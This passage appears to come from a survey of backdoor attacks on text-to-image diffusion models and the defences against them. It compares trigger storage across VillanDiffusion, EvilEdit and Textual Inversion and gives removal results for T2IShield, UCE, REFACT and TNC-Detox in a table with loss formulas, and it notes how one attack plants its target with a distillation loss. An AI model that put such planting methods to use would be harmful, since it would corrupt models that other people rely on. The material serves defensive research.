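The fixed picture was the only target that survived. The way each method stores the trigger probably explains this better than the picture does. Textual Inversion ties the target to one dictionary entry, and Struppek and colleagues' attack ties it to one character, so removing either breaks the link. VillanDiffusion trains the denoiser, which can learn to respond to a range of similar text embeddings, and a misspelt trigger may still fall within that range.

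The lower FID after rewording is surprising, because spelling errors can't repair a model. When Lin and colleagues tested rewording on VillanDiffusion in BackdoorDM, FID instead rose by 110 from 28.8, which would make the defence unusable. The two groups may have altered the prompts to different degrees, but it remains very uncertain how much rewording harms image quality.

In the same test, the MSE between the output and the planted cat rose from 0.001 to about 0.08. When Chou and colleagues used a cat as the target on face captions, pictures generated without the trigger had an average MSE of about 0.15. If the scales are comparable and each output is either a copy or an unrelated face, about half of the triggered prompts still produced the cat, and the defence is weaker than Chew and colleagues' 28% to 30% suggests.

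### Removing the backdoor from the weights

When a backdoor is in a separate LoRA file, the user can remove it by deleting the file. Removal takes more work if someone has merged the LoRA into the model or trained the backdoor directly into the model's weights.

One defence, T2IShield, finds the suspicious token and then edits the model to treat it like an empty prompt, using the same kind of matrix edit as EvilEdit. On VillanDiffusion, Lin and colleagues found that T2IShield raised the MSE by 0.16, about the level of an unrelated picture, so the cat had probably disappeared from most outputs. But FID also rose by 36, more than doubling. They describe existing defences as having limited effect on fixed pictures.

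*Backdoor Sentinel* compares two editing methods, UCE and REFACT, with its own removal method, TNC-Detox. Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by the FID on clean prompts, measured against pictures from a clean model:

| | Patch, one-character trigger | Patch, sentence trigger | EvilEdit | DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 100%, 39.3 | 100%, 41.2 | 47%, 36.3 | 93%, 54.8 |
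| REFACT | 0.5%, 39.4 | 75%, 41.2 | 37%, 36.8 | 82%, 54.8 |
| UCE | 0.8%, 128.5 | 0.1%, 46.7 | 0.6%, 112.4 | 91%, 73.3 |
| TNC-Detox | 0%, 43.5 | 0%, 46.6 | 4%, 44.4 | 2%, 35.1 |

UCE did the most damage when the trigger was a single character without a clear meaning. It also only partly repaired a model attacked with EvilEdit, where the trigger "beautiful dog" produced a zebra. Editing the phrase to mean nothing removed the zebra but didn't bring back the dog. REFACT hardly affected clean pictures, but it worked well only on the one-character trigger.

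The same paper tested detection on VillanDiffusion but did not test removal on it. The patch is therefore the only supplied picture in these removal tests whose pixels the backdoor has to copy. Results for the patch may be a poor guide to removing a whole picture, which changes the model's response to every word in the prompt.

Unlearning, a second approach, trains the model to respond normally to the trigger. *Backdoor Sentinel* describes two such methods, and both require the defender to know the trigger. Spatial Attention Unlearning compares the attention patterns of clean and triggered prompts and uses the difference to remove the trigger's effect. SKD-CAG, the method in *Sealing the Backdoor* (2025), uses distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The teacher is the backdoored model given a clean prompt, and the student is the same model given that prompt with the trigger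 added. The student learns to match the teacher's noise predictions and attention maps.

In outline, the noise part of that training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c^{+})-\hat\epsilon(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

where $c$ is the clean prompt's embedding, $c^{+}$ is the triggered prompt's, and $\hat\epsilon$ is the teacher. Zhai and colleagues planted their object backdoors with a loss of the same form, except that their teacher got the attacker's target prompt. The defender doesn't need a copy of the planted picture or a second, clean model. But if planting the picture also made ordinary images worse, the student would learn from that damaged output.

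TNC-Detox avoids the need to know the trigger. It starts from a prompt that a detector has flagged, and a language model writes 100 longer versions that keep the original text, so the trigger stays in whatever its form. A separate reference model then draws a normal picture for each version, and the backdoored model draws its own. The training loss is

$$\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_{\text{ref},t},t,c_p)-\epsilon\rVert_2^2+\lambda\cos\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_{\text{ref},t},t,c_p),\ \epsilon_\theta(x_{\text{bad},t},t,c_p)\big)$$

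where $c_p$ is the flagged prompt's embedding, and $x_{\text{ref},t}$ and $x_{\text{bad},t}$ are the normal and backdoored pictures with noise added. The first term is the ordinary noise loss on the normal picture. The second reduces the similarity between the predictions for the two pictures, to disrupt the path that leads to the target. Training takes only 50 steps and covers only the part of denoising where the detector found anomalies.

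Both the second term and the restriction to certain denoising steps improved removal. The full method reduced the average success rate of the four attacks from 85% to 1.5%. The rate was still 39% without the second term, and 30% when the same amount of training covered all denoising steps. Training longer on all denoising steps also removed the sentence-triggered patch, but 200 steps of this training raised the FID to 50.6, compared with 46.6 for the full method.

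There is some reason to expect this to work on a whole picture too. Pairing a triggered prompt with normal pictures directly contradicts what the backdoor taught the model, and Zhai and colleagues' patch disappeared quickly when ordinary fine-tuning happened to include the trigger at the start of its captions. But the reference model must be free of the same backdoor, and the defender has to check a few of the pictures it generates from the flagged prompt. That check is easier for a fixed picture than for a subtle change of style.
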